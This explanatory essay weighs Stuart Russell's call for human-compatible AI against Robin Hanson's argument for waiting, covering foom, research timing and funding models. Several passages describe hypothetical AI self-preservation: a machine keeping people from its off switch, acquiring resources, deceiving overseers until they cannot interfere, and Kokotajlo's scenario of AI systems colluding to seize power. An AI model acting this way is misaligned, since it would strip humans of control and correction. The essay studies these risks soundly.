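# Is it too early to redesign AI research around human compatibility?

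## Russell's proposal and the objection that it is premature

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a machine pursuing a fixed goal becomes dangerous once it is capable enough. He proposed that researchers instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review on the blog Overcoming Bias, that nobody yet knew even the rough outlines of how advanced AI systems would be organised, and that Russell had not made the case for so large a change. The timing matters because the machines in question did not yet exist. If Russell is right, each year of work on current designs adds to what someone must later rebuild, possibly in a hurry. But an early redesign would rest on guesses about machines nobody has seen, if Hanson is right, and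 would use money and talent that would do more good later.

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence there and wrote a leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and had publicly debated the dangers of AI for more than a decade before the book came out. They disagree about part of what researchers call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

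### Objectives and the standard model

In AI, an objective is a goal in a form that a machine can compute with. A satellite navigation system's objective is a short travel time, and a trading program's is profit. Optimising an objective means picking the available actions that score best by that measure.

Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model. People give a machine an objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. On this view, the better a machine's choices serve its objective, the more intelligent it is. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes some of the model's technical forms. A problem-solving program receives a cost for each action and a test for whether it has reached the goal, and it searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that passes the test. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives numerical rewards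 and learns the behaviour with the highest expected total, where later rewards count for less. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, minimising a cost or an error or maximising a measure of welfare.

Some readers doubted that the model deserves its name. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that no consensus of experts promotes it and that few people defend it against Russell. A commenter there replied that nearly all the field's algorithms assume some specification of the goal, whether or not anyone chose that approach deliberately, and named research on how robots interact with people as the one exception. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Russell's complaint is about what the algorithms need as an input, and it can be valid even if nobody defends the practice.

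Russell's everyday example of what can go wrong is a household robot with the task of feeding the children. Its owner is working late, the children are hungry and the refrigerator is empty. The robot has information about the nutritional value of the family cat but none about what the cat means to the family, so it cooks the cat. The robot achieved its objective without malfunctioning, but the objective left out the family's attachment to the cat.

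If a weak machine does damage, somebody can switch it off and correct the mistake. Russell thinks the standard model has worked so far only because machines were stupid and could not do much, which made such corrections possible. A machine that plans well enough will recognize that it cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off, so the best plan for achieving that objective includes keeping people away from the switch. Money and computing power help with almost any objective, so the best plan will tend to include acquiring those too. It may even include deceiving people about what the machine is doing until they can no longer interfere. None of this requires the machine to hate people or be conscious. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a version of this warning in 1960, after seeing a program learn to play checkers better than the man who wrote it.

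Russell believes the damage has already begun on social media. The programs that choose what users see are designed to maximise clicks, and he argues that they do so partly by pushing people towards more extreme views, which makes their clicks easier to predict. The evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in January 2020 in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, cited studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers, though he added that older versions of the algorithm may have been worse. Russell's argument about more capable machines does not depend on the social media case, but without it he has fewer real examples and must rely more on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist.

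### The three principles

Russell's alternative, human-compatible AI, rests on three principles:

1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

Russell offers these principles as guidance for the people who design AI systems, not as laws to write into the software. To explain "preferences", he asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full a life the reader might lead, and then saying which is better. Anything that could affect the answer counts as a preference, however far in the future it lies. The machine would keep a separate, uncertain model of each person's preferences and correct it as evidence came in, rather than being given one approved set of values.

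The second principle matters most. Under it, the robot in the kitchen is unsure how the family feels about the cat. Cooking it might be acceptable or might be a disaster, and asking takes little effort, so the robot asks. The same reasoning applies to the off switch. A person who reaches for the switch is giving evidence that the machine is about to do something the person does not want. Because the machine's only aim is to do what people want, it does better by letting the person switch it off. Russell and his colleagues have formalized this as the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it has to learn.

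A machine that was uncertain about what people want but could never learn more might as well average over the possibilities and pursue the average, which would again be a fixed objective. Russell explains in his 2022 essay that his model differs from the standard one because the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs. He also treats the standard model as a special case of his own, valid where people can state everything they care about that the machine could affect. This is nearly true for a program that plays Go on a simulated board, but far from true for a robot in a family kitchen.

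In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) again called for machines that treat human interests as not fully known. He said that people in the field might disagree about when AI would exceed human abilities, but almost none of them thought it impossible.

### Why Russell wants to begin early

Russell calls the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, "inherently unpredictable" because it depends on conceptual breakthroughs. He likes to quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who guessed in 1977 that the work would take between five and five hundred years.

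Russell's own estimate is about eighty years. It goes back to a 2015 meeting of the World Economic Forum, where he said, off the record, that superintelligence would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, reports that a newspaper article about the remark appeared less than two hours later. The estimate was cautious for the time, since most researchers surveyed in the late 2010s expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Russell was fairly confident that there was "some breathing space", because he thought several breakthroughs were still missing. If only one had been missing, he wrote, superintelligence could have arrived quite suddenly, when everyone was unprepared.

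Russell uses the example of an asteroid to explain why work should start at once on a problem eighty years away. If astronomers in 2019 had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act. Governments would set up an emergency project immediately, because nobody could tell in advance how long a defence would take to develop. The latest safe starting date depends on that development time as well as the date of impact, so while the development time is unknown, a distant impact is no reason to relax. He adds that NASA already studies ways to deflect asteroids, although it knows of none that poses a significant risk in the next hundred years.

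The comparison is a good reply to the claim that the danger is too far off to think about, but it is less convincing against Hanson. Astronomers who found such an asteroid would know what it was and roughly when it would strike, and would be missing only how long a fix would take. With AI, both the date and the form of the danger are uncertain. Hanson complained that people were being told only that some "thing" would "interact" with them at some point, and compared this to warning people in the year 1500 about nuclear weapons.

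In a September 2019 interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. One of the interviewers, Bergal (2019), thought in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that these long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. That may be true for those who expected AI within fifty years, but timelines explain less of his disagreement with Russell, whose figure of eighty years is not far from the lower end of Hanson's range. Two people could agree on eighty years and still disagree about whether anything useful can be done in the first ten.

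### What Russell is asking for

Hanson's first complaint is about the scale of the change Russell wants. In the Overcoming Bias review, he says that Russell's proposal amounts to telling AI and related fields that unless everyone wants to die, they must soon make "a huge and expensive change" to their usual approach. Russell does say that the standard model "must be replaced" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, and he writes in the book itself that AI must go in "a radically new direction". But he can also sound as if he wants very little. Nine pages earlier in the book, he quotes with approval a joke of Alexander's in which the sceptics say that "a couple of bright people" should start on preliminary parts of the problem but that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and the believers say the same in the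 opposite order.

Three different requests are in play here, and people on both sides tend to slide from one to another.

The smallest proposal is to fund research into how advanced AI might go wrong and what might prevent it. This research costs little, and its funders can stop or redirect it when they learn more. Hanson told AI Impacts that AI will at some point deserve a fair bit of effort and that nobody should ignore it completely, but that 2019 was probably the wrong time for whatever effort people were putting in.

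A research field is bigger, with its own conferences and training programmes and a growing number of people who make their careers in it. Hanson's interviewers suggested that building such a field early might be worthwhile even if advanced AI was far away. He disagreed, saying that a field is worth building shortly before people need it, so its supporters have to show that the time it takes to build roughly matches the time remaining.

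The largest request, the one Hanson calls a huge ask, is to change how everyone builds AI. Under the plan in Russell's 2022 essay, researchers would go through search, game playing, planning, reinforcement learning and the other branches of AI one at a time, and rebuild each without the assumption of a known objective. The definition of AI would change from machines that optimise a given objective to machines that are provably beneficial to people. Russell goes further in his book, where he suggests that similar ideas might apply to ordinary software and imagines a time when programs would have to follow approved design templates before anyone could sell them or connect them to the internet.

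Hanson overstates some details of Russell's proposal. He describes machines that would study everything all humans have ever done, combine it into a single picture of everybody's preferences, and use that picture for every automated decision. Russell proposes a separate model for each person, and his framework allows fixed objectives for sufficiently narrow tasks. But Hanson is right about the size of Russell's request, because rebuilding the foundations of a discipline takes more than a couple of bright people.

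The asteroid analogy supports some of the three requests better than others. An unknown preparation time is a good reason to begin research, and perhaps to build a field, but not to adopt a particular remedy. Engineers facing a real asteroid would compare several ways of deflecting it before committing to one. To justify the largest request, Russell also has to show that future machines will still run on fixed objectives unless researchers intervene, and that uncertainty about preferences is the right remedy. Hanson doubts that anyone was in a position to make such claims about future AI.

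His doubt covers both the architecture of AI systems and their organisation. Architecture is a system's internal design, including its components and how it learns and chooses actions. Organisation is how people divide systems up, own them, connect them and use them in the economy. Hanson told AI Impacts that both were unknown, even the terms on which people would buy AI. The difference matters for large language models, which are neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values) that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A company could put one such model in charge of a whole business, or run a thousand copies of it on small separate jobs. Things could go wrong in quite different ways in these two cases, even though the architecture would be identical.

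Russell thinks the change would be less painful than it sounds, because customers would pay for much of it. He argues that they will prefer machines that ask before acting and accept correction, and that a single news report of a household robot roasting a cat could put the industry out of business. He admits that competition can also work against the change, as it has among makers of self-driving cars, where he saw the race to be first crowd out careful engineering.

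The LessWrong *Book review* supported a fair amount of research into Russell's rules but gave them only a 5 or 10 per cent chance of being a good solution. The reviewer expected the rules to require a fairly large detour from the likely path to human-level AI, and thought it had been reasonable for most AI researchers to put off the question of uncertain objectives so far.

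## The argument for waiting and the replies to it

Hanson believes that most problems can wait until they turn up in some substantial form, and that anyone who wants to start much earlier has to explain why the case is an exception. He applies this to AI in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, in his 2020 review on Overcoming Bias and in a June 2022 post on the same blog, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. Together they contain an argument with six premises:

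1. People will know much more about advanced AI later than they know now.
2. Money that nobody spends now can earn a return, so there will be more of it to spend later.
3. Finding out how a system might fail, and preventing it, usually takes a concrete design to work on.
4. Most problems show themselves on a small scale before they do great damage, which leaves time to respond.
5. Early work therefore needs a special reason, and the only strong one is the possibility of a sudden jump to a very powerful AI system that nobody can correct afterwards.
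6. Such a jump is unlikely, because technical progress comes mostly in small steps.

Hanson concludes that most of the work on controlling advanced AI should happen later. His critics can reject that conclusion without refuting all six of his premises. If the damage came without warning, for example, it would hardly matter how much money people had saved.

### Foom and lumpiness

The sudden jump is nicknamed "foom". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared a blog with Hanson, made it his main argument for early work when the two began debating AI risk. In his scenario, computers stay weak and improve slowly until a single AI system unexpectedly becomes capable enough to overpower everyone else. Because nobody could predict the jump or correct it afterwards, only preparations made well in advance would help.

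Hanson accepts that reasoning. He told AI Impacts that if AI arrived all at once and fully formed, people would basically have to start work immediately. But he thinks that scenario is much less likely than Yudkowsky does. In 2022 he wrote that he was puzzled by the many experts who had given up on foom but still treated AI risk as an urgent project.

Hanson's doubts about foom rest mainly on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. In the interview he supposed that human-level AI was on average two hundred years away. If it depended on a single discovery that could come in any year, the chance of it arriving next year would be one in two hundred, which he thought high enough to act on. If it required many small advances, the lucky breaks and delays would mostly cancel out. It might then take 10 per cent more or less than two hundred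 years, and nobody would need to worry about next year.

The risk of an early surprise falls quickly as the number of discoveries needed for human-level AI grows. Suppose that k discoveries must follow one another, that each takes 200/k years on average, and that each has the same chance of coming in each year that researchers look for it. The total time has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 200/√k years. With one discovery, there is a 22 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives within fifty years. With four, the chance is about 2 per cent. With a hundred, it is practically zero, because the standard deviation is only 20 years, or 10 per cent of the average total time, which is Hanson's figure.

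This works only if researchers know roughly how many steps are left. Hanson admitted that for people with no idea of the distance, the date would still be almost random. He therefore also had to claim that people could tell AI was not close, and he relied on researchers with long and broad experience of the field, nearly all of whom, in his view, said so. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he later gave roughly 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and offered to bet that it would not come within thirty years. He also recalled that some impressive demonstrations in 1983 had convinced him that AI was near, so he left graduate school in physics, spent nine years in AI research and found that he had been quite wrong. He concludes that people are bad at judging how far the field has to go. But that is a reason to distrust long estimates as well as short ones, and it is hard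 to reconcile with his confidence about the next thirty years.

Hanson's evidence for small steps comes from the history of innovation. The most cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same from field to field, even in mathematics. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson also recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was on trend once computing power was taken into account, although it looked like a jump when playing strength was plotted against time. Most of this evidence concerns the size of each advance, which is only indirectly related to how much power an advance gives whoever has it.

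Hanson's own account of human origins shows why the difference matters. He thinks human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, with modest improvements in watching others, copying them, controlling the hands and making sounds. Those improvements took humans past the threshold for accumulating culture, and they then took over the planet. So small changes inside a system can have enormous effects outside it. Hanson said he would change his mind about AI if someone showed that a better architecture improved performance by a factor of ten or a hundred, rather than by about 10 per cent. But AI could cross a similar threshold and make a sudden jump without such an architecture, and his test would not detect it.

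Some of Hanson's critics think early work would be right even if foom is fairly unlikely. One of them argued this in a 2019 online discussion with Hanson, the computer engineer Wei Dai and several others. If progress is slow and problems become visible, governments and companies will spend heavily on them anyway, so a little extra money today would make almost no difference. If foom happens, there will be no chance to spend more. The critic concluded that a donor who thinks the two equally likely should prepare for foom. Hanson's rule, in his 2022 post, is that unlikely scenarios deserve proportionally small budgets. He told AI Impacts that funders could adjust those budgets for how extreme a scenario was and how much influence they had over it, but only tentatively, because nobody knows either before exploring the scenario.

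The critic has the better rule, since the best use of a donation depends on what others will spend as well as on probabilities. But this rule doesn't affect Hanson's sixth premise. A donor who follows it must also find something useful to do about foom in advance, and the other premises bear on whether they can.

### Money, time and talent

If human-level AI is eighty years away, as Russell guessed, money invested at 5 per cent a year after inflation will have grown about fiftyfold by the time it arrives. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off between spending and saving. Hanson's version assumes, as he said in the discussion with Dai, that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people put into it and much less on the number of years they take. He granted that some problems need a certain amount of time regardless of resources, but did not think this was one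 of them.

Several participants disagreed. One pointed out that some sciences had received a thousand times more resources without progressing a thousand times faster, and suggested that the easy discoveries might have gone first, that only a few exceptionally talented people might matter, or that large numbers of researchers might be unable to keep track of one another's work. Another compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty average physicists could not have done it in Einstein's place and that fifty Einsteins would not have done it fifty times as fast.

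A third participant, drawing on software development, guessed that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. This is only a rule of thumb, and it fails for a programmer working alone. On Hanson's assumption, a hundred people can do in one year what ten people do in ten years. Under the logarithmic rule, doing the same work in one year would take ten billion people.

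The same participant saw an exception. If a small team could solve the problem with a single breakthrough, as happened with public-key encryption, fifty independent teams would have many more chances of finding it than one. The moon landing was different because the work had to fit together. So a late surge of funding could work well if alignment needs one good idea, but badly if alignment has high serial depth, meaning that it needs a long series of results, each dependent on the one before.

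Given these objections, Hanson's assumption fails as a general rule about research. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that alignment has great serial depth. But Hanson was using the assumption to justify delay, so he needed some reason to think that money could solve alignment quickly. He said only that alignment did not look like a problem with great serial depth.

Dai's own objection was that keeping a researcher out of alignment today does not produce two researchers in thirty years. A donor can save money, but Dai expected money to be plentiful once the warning signs were clear, and qualified researchers to remain as hard to find as they were in 2019. The savings would then add to a large amount of money available for few researchers. Another participant added that a field's remaining problems grow more specialized as it matures, so newcomers need more years of training before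 they can begin.

Hanson answered that it did not matter whether people called it resources or talent, because if they had no influence over where it went, there was nothing to discuss. Dai agreed that talent could go elsewhere, such as to another charitable cause, and asked whether Hanson had something better to suggest. Dai's point still holds, because being able to move researchers between topics does not make it possible to store them. The second premise is therefore sound for money but wrong for talent. How much this helps the case for early work depends on how many years of training and previous results a later effort would need.

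### Working without a design

Hanson does not object to thinking about failures in advance, but he told AI Impacts that people almost never do this successfully from a sparse, abstract description. Engineers designing a nuclear plant have a plan to work from. They ask what would happen if a strut broke or a pipe burst, then check pairs of faults for the worst combinations and change the plan, though most of the failures they imagine never happen.

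His review of Russell gives an example of how much the missing design could matter. The researcher Eric Drexler had suggested that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each with a limited job. Such a system might contain no machine of the kind Russell fears, but it might have other problems, such as bad interactions between services, which people preparing for Russell's machine would not have expected.

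Dai thought that some of the necessary work did not depend on any particular design. The safest approaches to alignment seemed to require answers to hard philosophical questions, which could take a century or more to find, so Dai saw no reason to wait even if AI was very distant. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected useful work to begin once people saw what form the systems took. Dai asked why they could not do both. This exchange refutes neither Hanson's premise nor Dai's proposal, since an engineer's need for a plan is little evidence that philosophers need one. But Dai still had to show that the philosophical answers would make a practical difference to the machines, and the discussion ended well short of that.

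Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, instead assumed a design and asked what people should do if advanced AI turned out to be built much like the neural networks of the time. One of his proposals, iterated distillation and amplification, treats the AI system as a black box whose inner workings nobody understands. People use a combination of trusted AI systems to check a slightly more capable one. Once they trust the new system, they use copies of it to check the next, and so on. The interviewers also mentioned interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it not to.

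Hanson said he had no objection to Christiano's strategies if the assumption was true. He asked how likely these techniques were to lead to broad human-level AI within about twenty years, and how much attention the possibility deserved. This is a large concession, because it means that early work on a design is reasonable in proportion to the chance that the design will be used, and that people can do such work long before the machines exist. Christiano's approach meets the condition in Hanson's third premise without refuting the premise, so the two men are left disagreeing about how likely the assumption is to be true.

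The interviewers argued for building a field early in the similar hope that some of the problems its members worked on would also come up in later systems. Hanson compared this to telling people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thought they would have achieved nothing and that founding a field for that work would have been crazy.

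The year 1000 example is effective because the gap is so large. Hanson asked only for a rough match between the time a field takes to build and the time remaining, and he called it crazy to be off by a factor of ten or a thousand. If a field takes twenty years to build and AI is eighty years away, the factor is four. That may be somewhat early by his standard, but the mismatch is far smaller than in the year 1000 example. Still, to answer him, the field builders need to say how long their field will take to build and which problems will carry over. They had not done so in the interview, where one of them described the usefulness of the field's knowledge as an assumption.

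### Whether problems appear while they are small

Cars crash one at a time, and each crash does limited damage, so engineers can learn from real crashes. Hanson expects most problems with AI to be like this. In his 2022 post he imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI system to schedule its cars. If the system stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it.

Hanson also considers worse cases, in which an AI system running a firm stops responding to the investors, or one running an army stops responding to the government. Such a system might do substantial damage before anyone could cut off its supplies. But the danger is familiar from human managers and generals who seize control, and Hanson thinks the usual protections mostly work. Armies hold other armies in check, employees can leave for other employers, and owners can carry liability insurance where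 bystanders might get hurt, as they do with cars and planes. AI systems would also face competition from other AI systems, and people would have AI advisers.

Foom would break these protections, because one system would have no competitors. Hanson's critics needed to explain why the protections might also fail if AI improved gradually, and Christiano was the most prominent person who expected gradual progress and still wanted early work. Hanson read one of Christiano's essays as a claim that people would lose control of AI because it is hard to supervise an agent smarter than you. Economists have long studied such agency problems, and Hanson told AI Impacts that they had not found the problems to be worse when the agent was smart. Christiano replied that he had not been describing an agency problem. Hanson then took Christiano's worry to be about the redistribution of wealth. He could not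 see why AI would cause more of that than other large social changes, or why it called for early effort, and the two never settled what they disagreed about.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a more definite case in reply to Hanson's 2022 post. He thought AI systems would find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people, even if they had different goals and owners. Once they expected to win, they could seize power together, so competition between them would not protect people. Hanson found it plausible that AI systems would become powerful, but not that they would naturally unite against humans. Kokotajlo had compared people to horses, which lost out to a species better at cooperating, and Hanson answered that horses had not built humans or raised them to serve in a society of horses.

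Kokotajlo then imagined an island, Atlantis, which European traders reach in 1500. Its people hire Europeans as craftsmen and servants but forbid themselves to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought it obvious that the islanders should have been frightened long before then, even though the Europeans began as servants and the change was gradual. He included the ban because he expects people to be unable to keep up with AI however hard they try.

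The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks that slow change, or an initial period of service, is enough to keep people safe. But Kokotajlo assumes that the Europeans would act as a group, which was the point in dispute, so the reply weakens the fourth premise without defeating it.

Another weakness in the argument is that smooth progress does not guarantee early warning. If abilities grow slowly, people can see that AI is becoming more capable, but they may still not see how it will go wrong. The machine Russell fears would hide its plans until people could no longer interfere, and would meanwhile appear to work well. The taxi firm notices its problem only because passengers are standing in the rain. Hanson's argument depends on dangerous failures being just as visible.

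Even visible warnings have to come early enough. In his review of Russell, Hanson expected people to know a lot more about advanced AI a decade before it arrives. He later estimated from the rise of humans, farming and industry that the next great transition would last about a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. One critic objected that three past cases are too few to predict the length of a fourth. Dai had already said in 2019 that starting when there is a clear ten-year warning would be pretty hopeless. Hanson also expects the world to change very fast once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as people. The economy could then double every few months instead of about every fifteen years. That leaves little room for error in his estimate, because people would have to fix any problems they had missed before that point at many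 times the usual speed.

### Whether the warnings had already come

Hanson and Dai agreed that people should respond to warning signs. Dai suggested that the signs that made early work worthwhile might already have appeared. Dai cited Christiano as someone who did not expect foom and understood the reasons for waiting, but still thought the work urgent. In an interview Dai quoted, Christiano put the chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years at about 15 per cent, and within twenty years at about 35 per cent. He added that he was very uncertain and that the arguments on both sides seemed shaky.

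Hanson called these predictions crazy and extreme and offered to bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that full automation was a long way off if that rate continued. He also distrusted the people who claimed to see signs that it was near, because researchers in any field tend to ask for more funding for it. Dai replied that Christiano could have earned more elsewhere and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research.

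Dai then asked how likely an early arrival would have to be before Hanson thought substantial work worthwhile. This was the right question, because if someone says that people should wait for warnings but never says what would count as one, no evidence can show that the waiting should end. Dai conceded that there was no really good argument for expecting human-level AI within a few decades, only intuition and surveys. Each was asking the other for a threshold or forecast he could defend, and in 2019 neither had one.

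Hanson has given some idea of what he would watch. He told AI Impacts that it might be time to set up a tracking system so that people would know when to begin building a field or preparing the public. Experts could list the hard parts of many AI problems and record which parts machines could handle. He had also been studying a database of about eight hundred types of job in the United States, in which people had rated how automated each job was from one to five. About twenty-five mundane features of a job predicted half of the variation in its rating, and this pattern had hardly changed in twenty years. A sudden change would suggest that something new was happening. Later he proposed comparing spending on AI with spending on human labour, and said it would be time to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share was high.

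The economic measures show only what AI is already doing in ordinary businesses. Hanson himself said that the job ratings track AI's actual effects, not its extreme possibilities. The measures would be a good guide to when governments should prepare for unemployment, but a danger that might start inside an AI company could exist for years before they showed it.

### How much early work Hanson accepts

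Hanson thinks some people should always be working on AI risk, because someone has to keep asking whether it is time to do more, and nobody can judge that well without working on the problem to some extent. He told AI Impacts that a dozen people could be fine for this. He thought a hundred people were probably enough, and even ten might do, to think in general terms about what might go wrong and which approaches might help. He could also justify a hundred if the work advanced other subjects, as he thought it had in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.

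Hanson was more worried about everyone else. Very few people think seriously about the future, and in 2019 a large share of them were thinking about AI risk. He guessed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people were interested in the future as a sideline, and that many of them had settled on a danger they could do almost nothing about. He would have preferred a book with twenty chapters on different futures, one of them about AI risk.

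Such a crowd also raises false alarms. Hanson compares AI risk to space colonization, whose enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time has come. He thinks they have been wrong so often that people may not listen when they are right. An expert who says that a pipe in a nuclear plant will break soon loses credibility if it holds, but one who warns only that it could break does not. When his interviewers pointed out that most people in AI safety claimed only a small chance of a very large harm, Hanson answered that a hundred experts could keep to that message, but nobody could control what a hundred thousand fans said.

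He later added that fear could stop useful technology altogether. He thought regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential, and that the same could happen to AI.

These are reasons to be careful about publicity, but they are weak arguments against quiet research. Christiano's work on checking AI systems, for example, could have gone on without alarmed newspaper articles. Hanson's own example of restraint was experts in computer security, whom he praised for warning people cautiously and being roughly right. But he observed that most firms ignore them because the firms have more immediate business concerns. A small group of careful experts may keep its credibility and still fail to persuade anyone to act.

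### Resilience and institutional reform

By late 2026, some of the people whose views were closest to Hanson's wanted a lot of preparation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species or escaping human institutions. Hanson's 2022 post had started from a similar picture, in which many suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability, customers adopt them gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear.

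Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization and set out its position. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed at which people and organizations change to limit its effects more than the technology does. Superintelligence might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make trials faster, and they want serious reform of the institutions that organize knowledge, work and government. Some people would instead be satisfied that nothing much will happen soon.

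To manage the risks, they favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on every developer aligning its models or on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

They agree with Hanson that the time between a new ability and its full effect on society is long enough to be useful, and that existing institutions are valuable when trouble comes. Their plan to measure how well AI can do AI research also resembles the tracking system he wanted. They gave AI agents long, open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They intend to repeat the tests with newer models to get early warning if AI is becoming able to improve itself. These tests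 should give warning sooner than Hanson's job ratings because they measure an ability before businesses adopt it.

The disagreement is over what to do in the meantime. Hanson would collect general resources and wait for details, while Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change now. They can argue for resilience without the concrete design Hanson demands, because a hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better off whatever caused the failure. That also means their position offers little support to Russell, since people who prepare for many kinds of failure do not have to commit to one way of building machines.

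In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, disputes the 2025 essay's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems they have not aligned. If the project is right about the first claim, there will be much less time than Hanson and Kapoor's group are counting on.

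Hanson's position has hardly changed. In *AI is Acceleration*, a post that appears to date from February 2026, he writes that recent events have not taught people much more about the social effects of AI. He argues that most of their worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI would only bring sooner. He does recommend one precaution. People should want insurance now against suddenly losing their jobs, he says, because wages could fall below what they need to live on once AI can do nearly all human work.

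In the same post, Hanson says that descendants have always changed their values and eventually won most of their conflicts with their ancestors, and he expects AI systems, which he counts as humanity's descendants, to do the same. Preventing this would take powers that no generation has ever had over its descendants. The prediction is less reassuring than his 2022 claim that competition, insurance and the usual checks would keep the harm within familiar limits. It also helps explain why he is willing to wait. Russell wants to start early because he thinks people must never lose control of their machines, while Hanson thinks every generation has lost control of the next and that AI does not fundamentally change this. More evidence about lumpiness or warning times could bring them closer on when the danger would arrive, but they also disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

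## Models of when to work on a distant risk

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Russell worries that AI will be too hard to change later, while Hanson worries that people who try to change it early will not know enough to do it well.

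In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose advanced AI will have one of two equally likely designs, and safety research on one is useless for the other. A funder who pays for research now has an even chance of backing the wrong design. Waiting until the design is known avoids that risk, but may leave too little time to do the research.

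### A small example

Three numbers are enough for a rough version of this choice. The values below are invented, purely as an illustration.

- q is the chance that early work still applies once people know the architecture.
- w is the chance that enough time remains after they know it.
- g is the growth of saved resources, so that one unit saved now buys g units of work later.

A unit of work done now is worth q on average, and a unit saved for later is worth w × g. Early work wins when

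q > w × g

For a distant machine of unknown design, q might be 0.1, w 0.9 and g 2. Saving is then worth 1.8 and working now is worth 0.1, so the funder should wait. For a machine that is close and looks much like today's, q might be 0.5, w 0.3 and g 1.2. Saving is then worth 0.36 and working now is worth 0.5, so the funder should start. Hanson's claim that saved money grows concerns only g. For the near machine, savings would have to grow by more than two thirds, rather than the assumed one fifth, for waiting to be the better choice.

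The formula's worst fault is that it treats the decision as all or nothing. Suppose instead that results rise with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the result, and that early and late results add up. The best plan is then to spend about 0.6 per cent of the money now on the distant machine, or about 70 per cent on the near one. Even someone who shares Hanson's view of the odds would pay for a little early work, and Hanson does accept having a dozen or so researchers.

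The formula also leaves out what people learn from early work. A small project might show which warning signs to watch for, which raises w, or train people who later train others, which raises g. The three numbers aren't independent either. If advanced AI comes soon, it will probably resemble current systems, so q is high when w is low.

### Ord's five effects

The philosopher Toby Ord discussed these complications, without equations, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He asked when an hour of work on existential risks does the most good. These are risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

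An effect that Ord calls nearsightedness favours working later. The further off a threat is, the less people can see of its form, its likelihood and the best ways to tackle it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord writes that nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but that she had exposed herself to bad luck by not waiting.

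The other four effects favour working earlier. Course setting means noticing that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which saves more work the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, which is worth more at the start of a career than near the end. Growth covers anything that multiplies later effort. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. He was least sure of the fourth effect, serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

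Ord guessed that specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, whereas work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. If later research is the baseline for both guesses, the choice of what to do first could matter by a factor of a hundred. He therefore advised building general capacity first (money, supporters, skills and political influence), which could be applied to whatever the final problem proves to be, and leaving most of the specialist technical work to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was real or made the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

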